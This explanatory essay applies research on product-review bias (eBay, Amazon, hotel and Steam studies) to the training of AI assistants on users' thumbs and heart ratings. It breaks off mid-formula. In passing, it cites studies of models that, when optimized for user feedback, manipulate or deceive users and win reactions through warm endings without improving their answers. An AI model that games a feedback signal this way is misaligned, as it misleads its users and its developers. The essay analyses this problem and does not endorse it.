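# What research on incentivized product reviews teaches about training models on user ratings

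## How product reviews and thumbs-up ratings are collected and used

A product review is a buyer's public judgement of a purchase, written for other buyers. AI assistants collect much briefer judgements from their users. ChatGPT and Claude show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with their answers, and Meta AI lets users attach a heart to a message. Some of the companies behind these assistants use the clicks to train their next models. Economists have studied problems with product ratings for about two decades. They have found that few buyers rate, that those who do may be unusual, and that asking or paying people to rate can change what they write. How far these findings apply to assistants depends on how similar the two rating systems are.

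### How a marketplace rating works

Review systems date from the first online marketplaces. Unlike a shopper in a store, a buyer on eBay could not handle the goods before paying, a difference Tadelis stresses in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. The seller was a stranger who might misdescribe the item or never ship it. In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, the economist Andrey Fradkin explains that a record of past ratings gave sellers a reason to behave honestly and helped buyers see whom to avoid.

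On Amazon, a buyer opens a past order, gives the product one to five stars, and can add a headline, text and photos. Amazon then combines the product's star ratings into one overall rating. In 2015 it replaced the simple average with a machine-learned weighting, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Newer reviews and reviews from verified buyers now count for more. Shoppers see the overall rating beside the product and can filter the reviews by stars or search them for a particular feature.

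Marketplaces depend on buyers to volunteer reviews, as Park, Wu and colleagues point out in *Platform Intervention and Ecosystem Response*. A weighting formula can only reweight the reviews that exist, so buyers who don't leave one have no effect on a product's overall rating.

### How developers train an assistant

An assistant starts as a language model trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard structure of the later training that turns this model into an assistant. The model in the paper was OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

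The team hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to prompts, with higher scores for answers the contractors would probably have preferred. The last stage, reinforcement learning, involved no further human labelling. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

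Developers use the reward model's score as a proxy for what they care about, since having people judge every answer during reinforcement learning would cost far too much. They usually add a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its earlier version, because pursuing the score alone can damage other qualities. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives grammatical text as an example.

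Developers have since added much to this recipe. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), post-training now often includes synthetic data generated from a written constitution or specification for the model, though human feedback still plays a central role.

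### One answer, one click

The contractors' rankings break down into pairs: for this prompt, answer A beats answer B. The usual statistical model for such pairs, named after Bradley and Terry, links them to the reward model's scores r:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(prompt, A) − r(prompt, B) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so if a prompt's cheerful subject raises both scores equally, the increase cancels out.

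Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer without comparing it to another, so a thumbs-up on a birthday poem may be a reaction to the poem or to the birthday. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that hearts on Meta AI cluster in areas such as personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that users often add one to close a conversation warmly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that the standard training procedure does not directly apply to these ratings because it needs two answers to the same prompt.

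Han and colleagues trained their reward model as a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart, given the conversation. They labeled every message without a heart "no", whether the user disliked it or simply didn't react. The problem of cheerful subjects is probably milder here than it looks, because Meta's training procedure draws four answers to the same prompt and learns from the one that scores best. A subject that raises all four scores equally does not change which answer wins. Problems arise when something in the answer itself attracts hearts without making the answer better.

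Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, does without a separate reward model and learns from the yes-or-no labels directly. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as judging outcomes by gains and losses from a reference point. For each rated answer, the algorithm computes how much likelier the model is to write that answer now than before this round of training:

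r = log( probability now / probability before )

It then subtracts a reference point z, which estimates how far the model has drifted in general. An answer with a thumbs-up adds σ(β(r − z)) to the total that training is meant to increase, and an answer with a thumbs-down adds σ(β(z − r)). The constant β sets how soon further movement stops adding much to the total. The model therefore has to make liked answers more likely, and disliked ones less likely, by more than its general drift. When one kind of click is rare, the developer can give it more weight. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, the recommended weight on each thumbs-up is 10 to 15 times as large as the weight on each thumbs-down.

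One test of KTO used a single answer per prompt from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO still beat Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that learns from pairs. However, the labels in these experiments came from splitting up existing comparisons, so they test the format of the data but not what happens when labels come from the few users who choose to rate answers. In theory, KTO largely ignores examples very far from what the model currently does, which should reduce the effect of some misclicks. By default, it also favours the majority when labels contradict each other, so the model would learn a bias that most raters share.

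### Why developers want the clicks, and what they do with them

The obvious attraction of user ratings is that they are free, whereas contractors must be paid. Williams and colleagues add that satisfied users are good for business, and that a company could use individual feedback to tailor an assistant to each person. Han and colleagues argue instead that annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and that their judgement may not match what ordinary users want. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier conceded that InstructGPT's training reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

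Users rate only a small share of responses, but large products can still collect many ratings. In the data behind *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat left a thumbs rating on about 0.6% of turns. The rate for hearts on Meta AI is closer to 0.1% of messages, yet Meta built a training set of a million examples in which hearts made up a tenth. If none of those hearts is a duplicate, collecting them took roughly 100 million messages. Unlike contractors, who judge whatever is next in the queue, users choose whether to rate each response, and this choice makes the economics of reviews relevant to thumbs ratings.

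The clicks have at least three uses, and a bias in them does different damage in each.

The most direct use of ratings is as a training signal. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and Meta also used its heart model as a reward signal in training.

User feedback also helps developers decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This is an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares the outcomes. Han and colleagues propose adding an earlier check, in which the developer runs the reward model over a candidate's answers and holds back a version predicted to get fewer heart reactions. An A/B test can still give a fair comparison if only cheerful people rate,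 because both groups include them. It misleads when the new version changes who rates or wins approval for the wrong reason.

The simplest use of a rating is as a bug report. OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and an engineer can open the conversation to see what happened. One report is enough for this purpose, and it hardly matters whether the person who sent it is typical.

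An engineer can read the conversation behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because the two are collected together. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if they have otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic tells users in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the conversation for up to five years, separates it from their user ID, and may use it for training, research and studying user behaviour. These policies describe what the companies may do, but they do not establish that any particular model learned from the ratings, or how much.

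### Which role corresponds to which

| Role | In a marketplace | In assistant training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing rated | A product | An answer, or a whole model version | Reasonable |
| Rater | A buyer who chooses to review | A user who chooses to click | Close |
| Public audience | Other shoppers, and the seller | None | **Mismatch** |
| Seller and platform | Many sellers, one host | The developer is both | **Mismatch** |
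| Summary of ratings | Weighted star average | Reward model's score, or share of thumbs-up | Partial |
| Main reader | A person deciding what to buy | A training algorithm | **Mismatch** |

Thumb ratings are private, so someone who clicks a thumb sees no total, while an Amazon reviewer can see the current average before writing and knows that strangers will read the review. In *Introducing: Code Canary*, Benenson (2026) complains that responses to the satisfaction survey in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, go to Anthropic, and that users never learn whether others are also having a bad day with the model. Findings about reviews that depend on an audience, such as reviewers conforming to earlier ratings, therefore have no obvious counterpart in thumb ratings.

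Research on paid reviews finds that it matters whether the seller or the platform pays. In RetailWire's *Are Incentivized Reviews Still Biased Even With Full Disclosure?*, business professor Woochoel Shin says this is because Amazon has no interest in inflating one particular seller's rating, and reviewers know it. An AI developer is both platform and seller. It wants accurate ratings so it can find its model's faults, but it also has an interest in high ratings because the model is its own product. It is therefore hard to say in advance which set of findings applies to AI developers.

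The remaining difference is who or what uses the ratings, and it is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Algorithms use product ratings too. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021) notes that Amazon's search ranking takes them into account. But a ranking algorithm only moves existing products up and down a page, while a training algorithm changes the product itself to suit the ratings.

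### Organic, solicited and incentivized ratings

Much of the economics of reviews depends on why the buyer left a rating. Buyers write organic reviews without a reward or a special request. They write solicited reviews after a request, but without being offered a reward. They write incentivized reviews in return for a free product, a discount, a coupon or money. The reward is seller-initiated if it comes from the firm whose product is under review, and platform-initiated if it comes from the marketplace.

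All three kinds exist for AI. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user clicks unprompted is organic. ChatGPT sometimes solicits feedback by showing two answers and asking which the user prefers. One user objected to "testing for you for free" in a forum post titled *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*. Google's *Feedback* policy describes a similar occasional vote in AI Studio. The Claude Code survey is also solicited, but Anthropic rules out training on the responses in *Data usage*, so they cannot bias a model through training.

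Incentivized ratings of AI are rare. The clearest case was Yupp, a site that paid users to compare answers from hundreds of models (Tom's Guide, *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*). It has since shut down, Nico reports in *Paid to use AI*. OpenAI gives some business customers free daily usage in return for sharing their data, but the offer doesn't depend on what they think of the answers (*Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). Contractors are also paid for their judgements, but they rate answers as a job and follow guidelines, so they are not very comparable to shoppers who get a coupon for a review.

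Most thumbs-up ratings are unpaid. Most product reviews may be too, since incentivized ones made up only 1.2% of the Amazon sample that Park, Aziz and Lee studied in *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?*. Findings about organic reviews therefore apply more directly to thumbs-up ratings than findings about paid ones. Paid reviews have attracted a large share of the research, partly because a change in the rules on payment creates something close to an experiment. Economists can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Park, Shin and Xie (2023), in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, call the inflation of paid ratings well documented, but it would be a mistake to assume the same inflation in unpaid thumbs-up ratings. Applying a lesson from paid reviews requires an argument that whatever payment did to reviewers,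 by drawing in different people or by making them feel they owed something, also happens to an assistant's unpaid users.

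## Who leaves a rating and who stays silent

Thumbs ratings can mislead a developer even when nobody pays for them. Most answers receive no rating, and the few that do may be systematically better or worse than the rest. The resulting error, called selection bias, also affects Amazon reviews, and a little algebra gives its exact size.

### How silence moves an average

Let q stand for the quality of an answer, measured as the rating its user would give if everyone had to rate honestly. Let p stand for its response propensity, the probability that it receives any rating at all. The true mean over all answers is E[q], where E means "the average of". Among the rated answers, each one counts in proportion to its chance of receiving a rating:

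mean among raters = E[qp] / E[p]

The covariance of q and p measures whether the two rise and fall together, and it equals E[qp] − E[q]E[p]. Substituting this into the first formula gives the bias:

mean among raters − true mean = Cov(q, p) / E[p]

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 800 of them are good. Suppose also that everyone who rates gives good answers a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down. The approval rate then depends on which answers people rate.

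| Good answers rated | Bad answers rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | 2 | 89% |

In the top row the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.01 − 0.04) = −0.0048, and the average propensity is 0.016. Dividing the covariance by the average propensity gives −0.30, so measured approval is 30 points below the true 80%. In the middle row users rate only one answer in a hundred, yet measured approval is exactly right, because a low response rate causes no bias when it is the same for good and bad answers. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would reduce the random error in any row but not the bias.

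The same result is simpler for thumbs ratings. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the true ratio of good to bad answers, multiplied by the probability that people rate a good answer divided by the probability that they rate a bad one. In the top row, the true ratio is 4 to 1 and the multiplier is a quarter, so the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is 1 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to A/B tests. A test can still identify the better version when both versions share the same rating bias, but it can fail when the bias differs between them. If users are four times as likely to rate bad answers as good ones, a version with 90% good answers gets 69% approval and one with 80% gets 50%, so the better version still wins. But suppose the old version has 80% good answers and users rate those twice as often as the bad ones, as in the bottom row. If the new version has 85% good answers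 and users rate good and bad ones equally often, approval falls from 89% to 85%.

We can't tell from the clicks alone which row of the table applies. Eight thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down would also appear if 500 of the 1,000 answers were good and users rated 1.6% of everything, or if only 200 were good and users rated 4% of the good ones and 1% of the bad. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, attribute this to having three unknowns (the share of good answers and the response rates for good and bad answers) but only two useful counts. Any statistical correction therefore needs some outside information about who clicks. In their simulation, GPT-4 had scored 62% of the answers as good, but raw approval was 26% when dissatisfied users were made up to ten times as likely to respond.

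### Why reviews pile up at the extremes

Economists first noticed the problem in the shape of review scores. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. The ratings cluster at five stars, dip in the middle and rise again at one star, so a chart of them looks roughly like the letter J. If most buyers find a product decent and a few love or hate it, the chart should instead have a hump in the middle. A statistical test rejected a single hump for 90% of products with at least 20 reviews. Even products that average three stars have the J shape, so a three-star average usually means that reviewers disagreed.

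The pattern extends well beyond Amazon. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, used over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms to study how common it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, summarize this research as showing that reviews cluster at the positive end on most platforms, and that their polarization varies with how selectively customers review.

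To test whether buyers are really as divided as Amazon ratings suggest, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked all of them to review it on a website made to look like Amazon's. Sixty did. Their ratings clustered near the middle, with an average of 3.12 stars, and only about 10% chose one or five stars. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, and more than 60% of its reviews gave one or five stars.

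Two kinds of selection could produce this gap. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so many who would have hated the CD never review it, which raises the average rating. Buyers with strong feelings are also more likely to write a review, either to brag or to moan, but this doesn't necessarily raise the average. If delighted and furious buyers are equally common and equally likely to write, the covariance is zero and the average is correct, even though the chart shows too few moderate ratings.

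The experiment cannot show how much of the gap each kind explains, because the students, unlike Amazon's reviewers, had not chosen the CD and all had to give an opinion. It also used a single album, and someone handed a CD for a study may care less about it than someone who paid for it. So it is good evidence that voluntary reviews can misrepresent what a general audience would think, and weaker evidence about the opinions of buyers who left no review.

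Strong feelings may also affect who leaves a review because they last longer. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2022) argue in *Extremity bias in online reviews* that customers with moderate experiences drop out of the pool of potential reviewers sooner than customers with extreme ones. Suppose every customer who still has a review in mind has a 2% chance of writing it on any given day. If delighted customers keep it in mind for 30 days and moderately pleased customers forget after 5, 45% of the delighted customers will write one, compared with fewer than 10% of the moderately pleased. In a field experiment, an email that asked for a review without offering a reward made the ratings less extreme, as one would expect if some moderate customers had forgotten.

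Forgetting is probably a smaller problem for assistants, because the thumbs buttons are directly under the answer and most users who click presumably do so within a minute or two. But the buttons still miss moderate opinions because they offer no middle rating. A user who thinks an answer deserves three stars out of five has to choose thumbs up, thumbs down or no rating, and leaving no rating takes the least effort.

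### What eBay's silent buyers thought

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) estimates the opinions of eBay traders who left no rating. Buyers and sellers could rate each other, so when one stayed silent, the other's rating still gave some information about the trade. The study covers 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left ratings in 68% of them, and 99% of those ratings were positive.

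The method assumes that a trade leaves each party satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, and that each party either reports this honestly as a positive, neutral or negative rating or stays silent. By the published counts, sellers stayed silent in 16% of auctions where the buyer left a positive rating and 44% of those where the buyer left a neutral or negative one. Trades that went badly for the buyer were more likely to have gone badly for the seller too, so the higher figure suggests that unhappy sellers tend to stay silent. The mix of happy and unhappy sellers differs between auctions with positive, neutral and negative buyer ratings, which gives three equations for the three unknown rates at which sellers report each kind of outcome. The rates for buyers can be worked out the same way from sellers' ratings.

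| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of leaving a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 2% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

These figures reproduce the puzzling pattern they were meant to explain, in which 99% of ratings are positive even though nearly a fifth of buyers were unhappy. Satisfied buyers who left a rating make up 67.2% of all buyers, and buyers who left any rating make up 67.9%. Mildly dissatisfied buyers are missing from the ratings because they almost never left one. The estimate for very dissatisfied buyers is uncertain because there were so few of them, with a plausible range of 22% to 77%.

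A more detailed version of the model, which also used the timing of the ratings, put the satisfied share at 79% and showed that the two parties strongly influenced each other. After a seller left praise, a satisfied buyer became about three times as likely to return it at any given moment, while a mildly dissatisfied buyer became only about a third as likely to post a neutral rating. Very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain, apparently because the seller had used its one rating and could no longer retaliate.

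The exact percentages depend on assuming that buyers rate honestly, so a slightly disappointed buyer who left praise to be polite counts as satisfied. The sample also covers only one kind of product. Still, the general finding fits the counts well, and it is hard to believe that 99% of auctions with strangers went smoothly.

These findings may only partly apply to assistants. An assistant doesn't rate its users, so they needn't fear retaliation for a thumbs-down or feel obliged to return a thumbs-up. That removes much of the reason for eBay's flattering scores. Users may still be reluctant to report a mild disappointment, because doing so takes effort and brings them little benefit.

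### When silence is informative

If unhappy buyers tend not to leave ratings, then a missing rating is evidence about the seller. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used this idea to measure seller quality. They divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, rather than by all ratings as eBay's usual score did, so a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller.

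If two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, the usual score is 99% for both. If one made 125 sales and the other 200, the new score is 79% for the first and about 50% for the second.

Nosko and Tadelis tested the new score against buyers' later purchases. Buyers who had bought from a seller with a higher score were more likely to buy on eBay again, although eBay did not show them the score. In a controlled experiment, eBay then used the score to rank search results for some buyers, and those buyers were also more likely to return. This evidence is stronger than the eBay estimates in the table above because it does not depend on assumptions about who reports honestly.

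The measure works because silence was unusual on eBay. Dellarocas and Wood estimate that about 55% of silent buyers were dissatisfied, compared with 18.5% of all buyers. Silence is much less informative when hardly anyone rates. In the top row of the table with 1,000 answers, users are four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Even so, 19.5% of the 984 unrated answers are bad, compared with 20% of all answers, so a developer can learn almost nothing about an answer from the lack of a rating.

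Counting silence against the seller is an imperfect measure even on eBay. Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were less inclined to rate sellers who already had a high feedback score, perhaps because new sellers need the ratings more. The measure would therefore slightly penalize sellers for being established.

### Do satisfied or dissatisfied users click more?

Assistants have no second party whose ratings could fill in the gaps, and there is little evidence about which users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines*, Google's study of Cider Chat, followed 372 developers for nine weeks in 2025. They exchanged about 36,000 turns with the assistant and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so a user who rated one answer often rated another soon after. The 200 ratings therefore contain less information than 200 independent ones would.

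The study also looked for opinions among users who didn't click. A language model classified the tone of each follow-up prompt, on the theory that a developer who writes "this doesn't work" is commenting on the previous answer. About 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one, together more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs provided. When two of the researchers labelled 150 sample prompts by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

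Dissatisfied developers have a practical reason to complain in a prompt, since the next answer may fix the problem, whereas satisfied developers can take the code and leave. A thumbs-down fixes nothing in the current conversation, so dissatisfied developers may not be seven times as likely to leave a rating. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative tone. The two tended to agree, which suggests that tone reflects how satisfied users are, but this doesn't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating.

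The Cider Chat study included only developers who had made more than ten requests, so it left out anyone who tried the assistant briefly and gave up. Those developers are comparable to the people who never bought the CD. Among the developers included, those whose prompts were more negative in the first few weeks were slightly less likely to be using the assistant a month later. Any assistant loses some of its critics this way, along with the thumbs-down ratings they would have given.

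Findings from other sources differ. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, assume that dissatisfied users respond more. They cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of the answers were good. By the ratio rule above, users of that system must have been about nine or ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. However, the figures come from their own earlier publication about a correction method, and it would be more convincing if people had read and checked a random sample of the answers.

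Data from online shops give some support to the same view. In *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, Askalidis and Malthouse (2016) found that at four retailers, reviewers who came to the site on their own gave 3.88 stars on average, while buyers who wrote after an email request gave 4.3. They interpret this as a sign that unhappy customers are more motivated to write unprompted. However, the two groups also differed in that only people who reviewed on the site could see the existing ratings.

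On eBay, satisfied users were more likely to leave a rating. Roughly 75% of the thumbs ratings of Claude studied by Sharma and colleagues are positive, but this doesn't show that satisfied users rate more often there too. If 75% of Claude's answers were good, users would be rating good and bad answers at the same rate. If 90% were good, users would be three times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and the ratings would make Claude look worse than it is.

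These results conflict less than they seem to, because people's reasons for leaving a rating differ by product. eBay's traders exchanged praise as a courtesy. A programmer whose code won't run has a reason to complain, but perhaps little reason to leave praise when it does run. Someone who has just had a comforting conversation may want to end it on a friendly note. An AI company therefore can't assume that its ratings are biased in the same direction as those for another company's product, or perhaps even those for another feature of its own.

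The direction of the selection bias can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the conversations had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. Any trend in thumbs data, including an encouraging one, is uncertain for the same reason.

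### When silence counts as a "no"

The bias described so far comes from treating rated answers as typical. A developer can avoid this by including unrated answers in the training data, but those answers then need a label. Meta's heart model labels every message without a heart "no". This is the same arithmetic that Nosko and Tadelis used, with positive reactions divided by all messages, but here only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart.

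In a hypothetical example, two answers to the same prompt are each shown to 100,000 people. Answer A pleases 90% of its readers, and 0.1% of those leave a heart. Answer B pleases only 60%, but it ends on a warm note, and 0.5% of those it pleases leave a heart. A receives 90 hearts and B receives 300. Another 89,910 people liked A, but their silence counts as a "no". A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will therefore score B more than three times as high as A, although A pleases more people.

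The probability of a heart is the product of two things:

P(heart) = P(reader likes the answer) × P(reader leaves a heart, if they like it)

In the example, the first factor favours A by 1.5 to 1 and the second favours B by 5 to 1, so the second decides the outcome. On eBay, the second factor could affect the outcome much less. About 82% of satisfied buyers left praise, and that share could not exceed 100%, so a large difference between sellers in positive ratings per sale probably reflected a difference in satisfaction. A reaction rate of 0.1%, however, can rise fivefold without anyone noticing. More data and a better reward model make this problem worse, if anything, because they let the model learn more precisely what makes people react.

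This bias distorts approval even if pleased and displeased readers are equally willing to leave a rating, as long as one answer provokes more reactions than another. The bias in the table of 1,000 answers, by contrast, arose because users were more willing to rate good answers than bad ones, or the reverse.

Training only on rated answers would avoid this particular error. If displeased readers gave a thumbs-down as readily as pleased readers gave a thumbs-up, A would receive 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and B would receive 300 and 200. Approval would then be 90% and 60%, which is correct. But the developer would discard nearly all of the conversations and would again depend on the two groups being equally willing to click. This method also needs a negative button, so a developer who has only hearts must find negative examples among the unrated answers.

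## What changes when people are asked to rate

When too few users leave ratings, or an unusual mix of users does, companies can ask for more. Shops email their customers for reviews, and some assistants interrupt a session to ask how it is going. These requests offer no reward, so they avoid the problems that payment brings, but researchers disagree about whether they make ratings more informative.

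Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement to three theories. The first is that voluntary reviews suffer mainly from selection bias. Requests reach people who would otherwise have stayed silent, especially those with middling experiences, and the extra reviews reduce random error. The second is that people tend to volunteer reviews when a product turns out better or worse than they expected, so a run of voluntary complaints often means that something has changed. Someone who writes only because a box popped up may have no such change to report, and their review dilutes the others. The third, from research on rating inflation, is that requests push scores toward the maximum, where they can't vary much.

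### Who answers a request

The cleanest evidence on who answers comes from a large hotel group that emailed guests a satisfaction survey and kept their 1-to-10 scores private. In 2014 it began asking a random quarter of those who finished the survey to post a public review. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, could therefore see how satisfied guests were even if they never posted a review. The data cover 389,789 survey takers, of whom 96,646 got the request.

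The request had an enormous effect, perhaps because people who have just agreed to fill in a survey find it awkward to refuse a second favour. The published coefficients imply roughly these chances of posting a review:

| Private score | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

When no one asked guests to post, the angriest were more than six times as likely to do so as those who gave a 7. A request reduced that ratio to 1.6, so it removed much of the selection bias.

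Karaman measures the remaining distortion with a standard formula for the distance between two distributions:

D = Σ a(s) × log( a(s) / b(s) )

Here a(s) is the share of all survey takers with private score s, and b(s) is the share of reviewers with that score. D is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of private scores. It was 0.078 for guests who posted unprompted and 0.016 for those who posted after a request.

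The average rating hardly changed, however. In a simulation of a typical hotel, guests' private scores averaged 4.41 on a five-star scale. Public reviews averaged 4.51 if the hotel asked everyone and 4.49 if it asked no one. Delighted guests were over-represented to a similar degree in both cases, and were numerous enough to dominate the average. The request mainly made the ratings less spread out.

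Guests who posted unprompted also saw the hotel's existing average while they wrote, and many moved their own rating toward it. This conformity made their reviews more representative because it moderated extreme ratings. Thumbs ratings are private, so conformity doesn't moderate them in this way.

Only about 2% of guests answered the survey invitation. The experiment shows that asking guests for reviews makes reviewers resemble survey takers, but it can't show whether survey takers are like the rest of the guests.

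### Higher scores and vaguer reviews

Elsewhere, requests did raise the average. Askalidis and Malthouse found that the average rating rose from 3.8 stars in the three months before retailers began emailing buyers to 4.1 in the three months after. Reviews prompted by email were about half as long as voluntary ones (160 characters against 300). Their ratings also held steady over a product's life, whereas voluntary ratings fell by about a quarter of a star between the first review and the twentieth.

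Askalidis and Malthouse take the steadiness as a good sign, since earlier ratings could not sway the emailed reviewers. But the dilution theory also predicts steady ratings if people who write on request pay less attention to what has changed. The emails went only to verified buyers, while almost none of the voluntary reviews had a "Verified Buyer" badge, so some of the gap may reflect who had bought the product.

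Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, studied a TripAdvisor programme that lets hotels email guests for reviews. It began in 2012, and TripAdvisor requires a label on the solicited reviews, according to HKUST (2025). The study compared hotels' TripAdvisor reviews with the same hotels' reviews on Expedia, which had no such tool at the time. After a hotel joined, its number of monthly reviews rose by 34.3% and its average rating by 0.151 stars, while the average review became 16.9% shorter. Reviews also became vaguer. Wang (2026) reports that voluntary reviewers wrote about breakfast, parking and internet speed, while solicited reviewers wrote about "exceptional quality" and "staff courtesy".

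Organic reviews fell by 15.5%. A hotel that used to get 100 reviews a month would now get about 134, roughly 85 organic and 50 solicited. If the organic ratings stayed the same, the solicited ones must be about 0.4 stars higher than the organic ones to lift the average by 0.151, which is close to the gap between emailed and voluntary reviews at the retailers.

Organic reviews may have fallen partly because the same guests now used the convenient link in the email. Wang argues that the requests also discouraged reviewing, since people whose first review had been organic wrote fewer reviews of any kind once hotels started asking. In this view, being asked makes a review feel like a chore for the hotel rather than a favour to other travellers. Voluntary reviews fell at the retailers too, from 30 a day to 19, but Askalidis and Malthouse found that the previous year's trend already predicted the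 drop. Travellers on TripAdvisor may feel a stronger sense of community than people buying bedding, which could explain the difference.

The hotel group sent its requests at random, which may explain why they did not change the average rating. TripAdvisor's hotels chose whether to join, and Karaman cites a press report that some sent requests only to guests they expected to leave positive reviews. If that was common, part of the 0.151-star difference comes from hotels choosing whom to ask.

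### A prompt after three hours of play

An AI developer also needs to know whether the ratings users give when asked still show that a product has got worse. Chen and colleagues studied this on Steam, a large store for PC games. Games are a better parallel to AI assistants than hotels are, because developers keep changing them after release. Players who review a game on Steam either recommend it or don't, and the store shows the share who do.

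In October 2019 Steam's software began asking players to review games they had recently played. Valve, which runs the store, doesn't publish when the prompt appears, but the first one evidently comes at three hours of play. Every review shows how long its author had played, and after the change players wrote 2,316 of the reviews in the data at 179 minutes and 11,163 at 180. Before the change, the counts were 3,255 and 3,390.

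This sharp threshold made a natural experiment possible. Someone who reviews a game after 2 hours and 50 minutes should be much like someone who does so after 3 hours and 10 minutes, except that the second person may have seen the prompt. Chen and colleagues subtracted the jump at the three-hour mark before the launch from the jump there after it, which removes the effect of anything else special about three hours. They applied this method, called a difference in discontinuities, to 21.6 million reviews of 315 games.

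There were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the three-hour threshold as just below it, and the jump in the positive share grew by 6.6 percentage points. About 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those just below the threshold. The added reviews were also short, with 71% under 50 characters. Across all playing times, positive reviews per day rose 2.8-fold and negative ones only 1.25-fold. Players who hate a game have often quit before the third hour, so the prompt mostly reaches people who like it.

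The ranking of games changed little at first. With 50 reviews per game, the correlation between players' scores and critics' scores was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 after. The correlation had fallen by 2021–22, especially with 200 reviews per game, but it is unclear from the study whether the prompt caused the drop.

Scores became much worse at tracking change once people were asked to rate. Chen and colleagues used reviews from people who had played for less than two hours, and so had not reached the prompt, as a baseline. They calculated pass-through, the share of a monthly change in those reviews that also appears in reviews from people who had played longer.

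| Playing time at review | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 hours, below the threshold | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3–4 hours, above the threshold | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Before the prompt was introduced, when early reviews fell by 10 points in a month, the score at 3–4 hours fell by about 7 points, compared with about 2 afterward. The same comparison at other cutoffs between 2 and 12 hours showed almost no difference, so the change at 3–4 hours was probably due to the prompt.

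### Why a high score barely moves

Part of this loss is arithmetic. Let R be the positive share and x the logarithm of the ratio of praise to complaints. A small change in x moves the score by:

change in R = R(1 − R) × change in x

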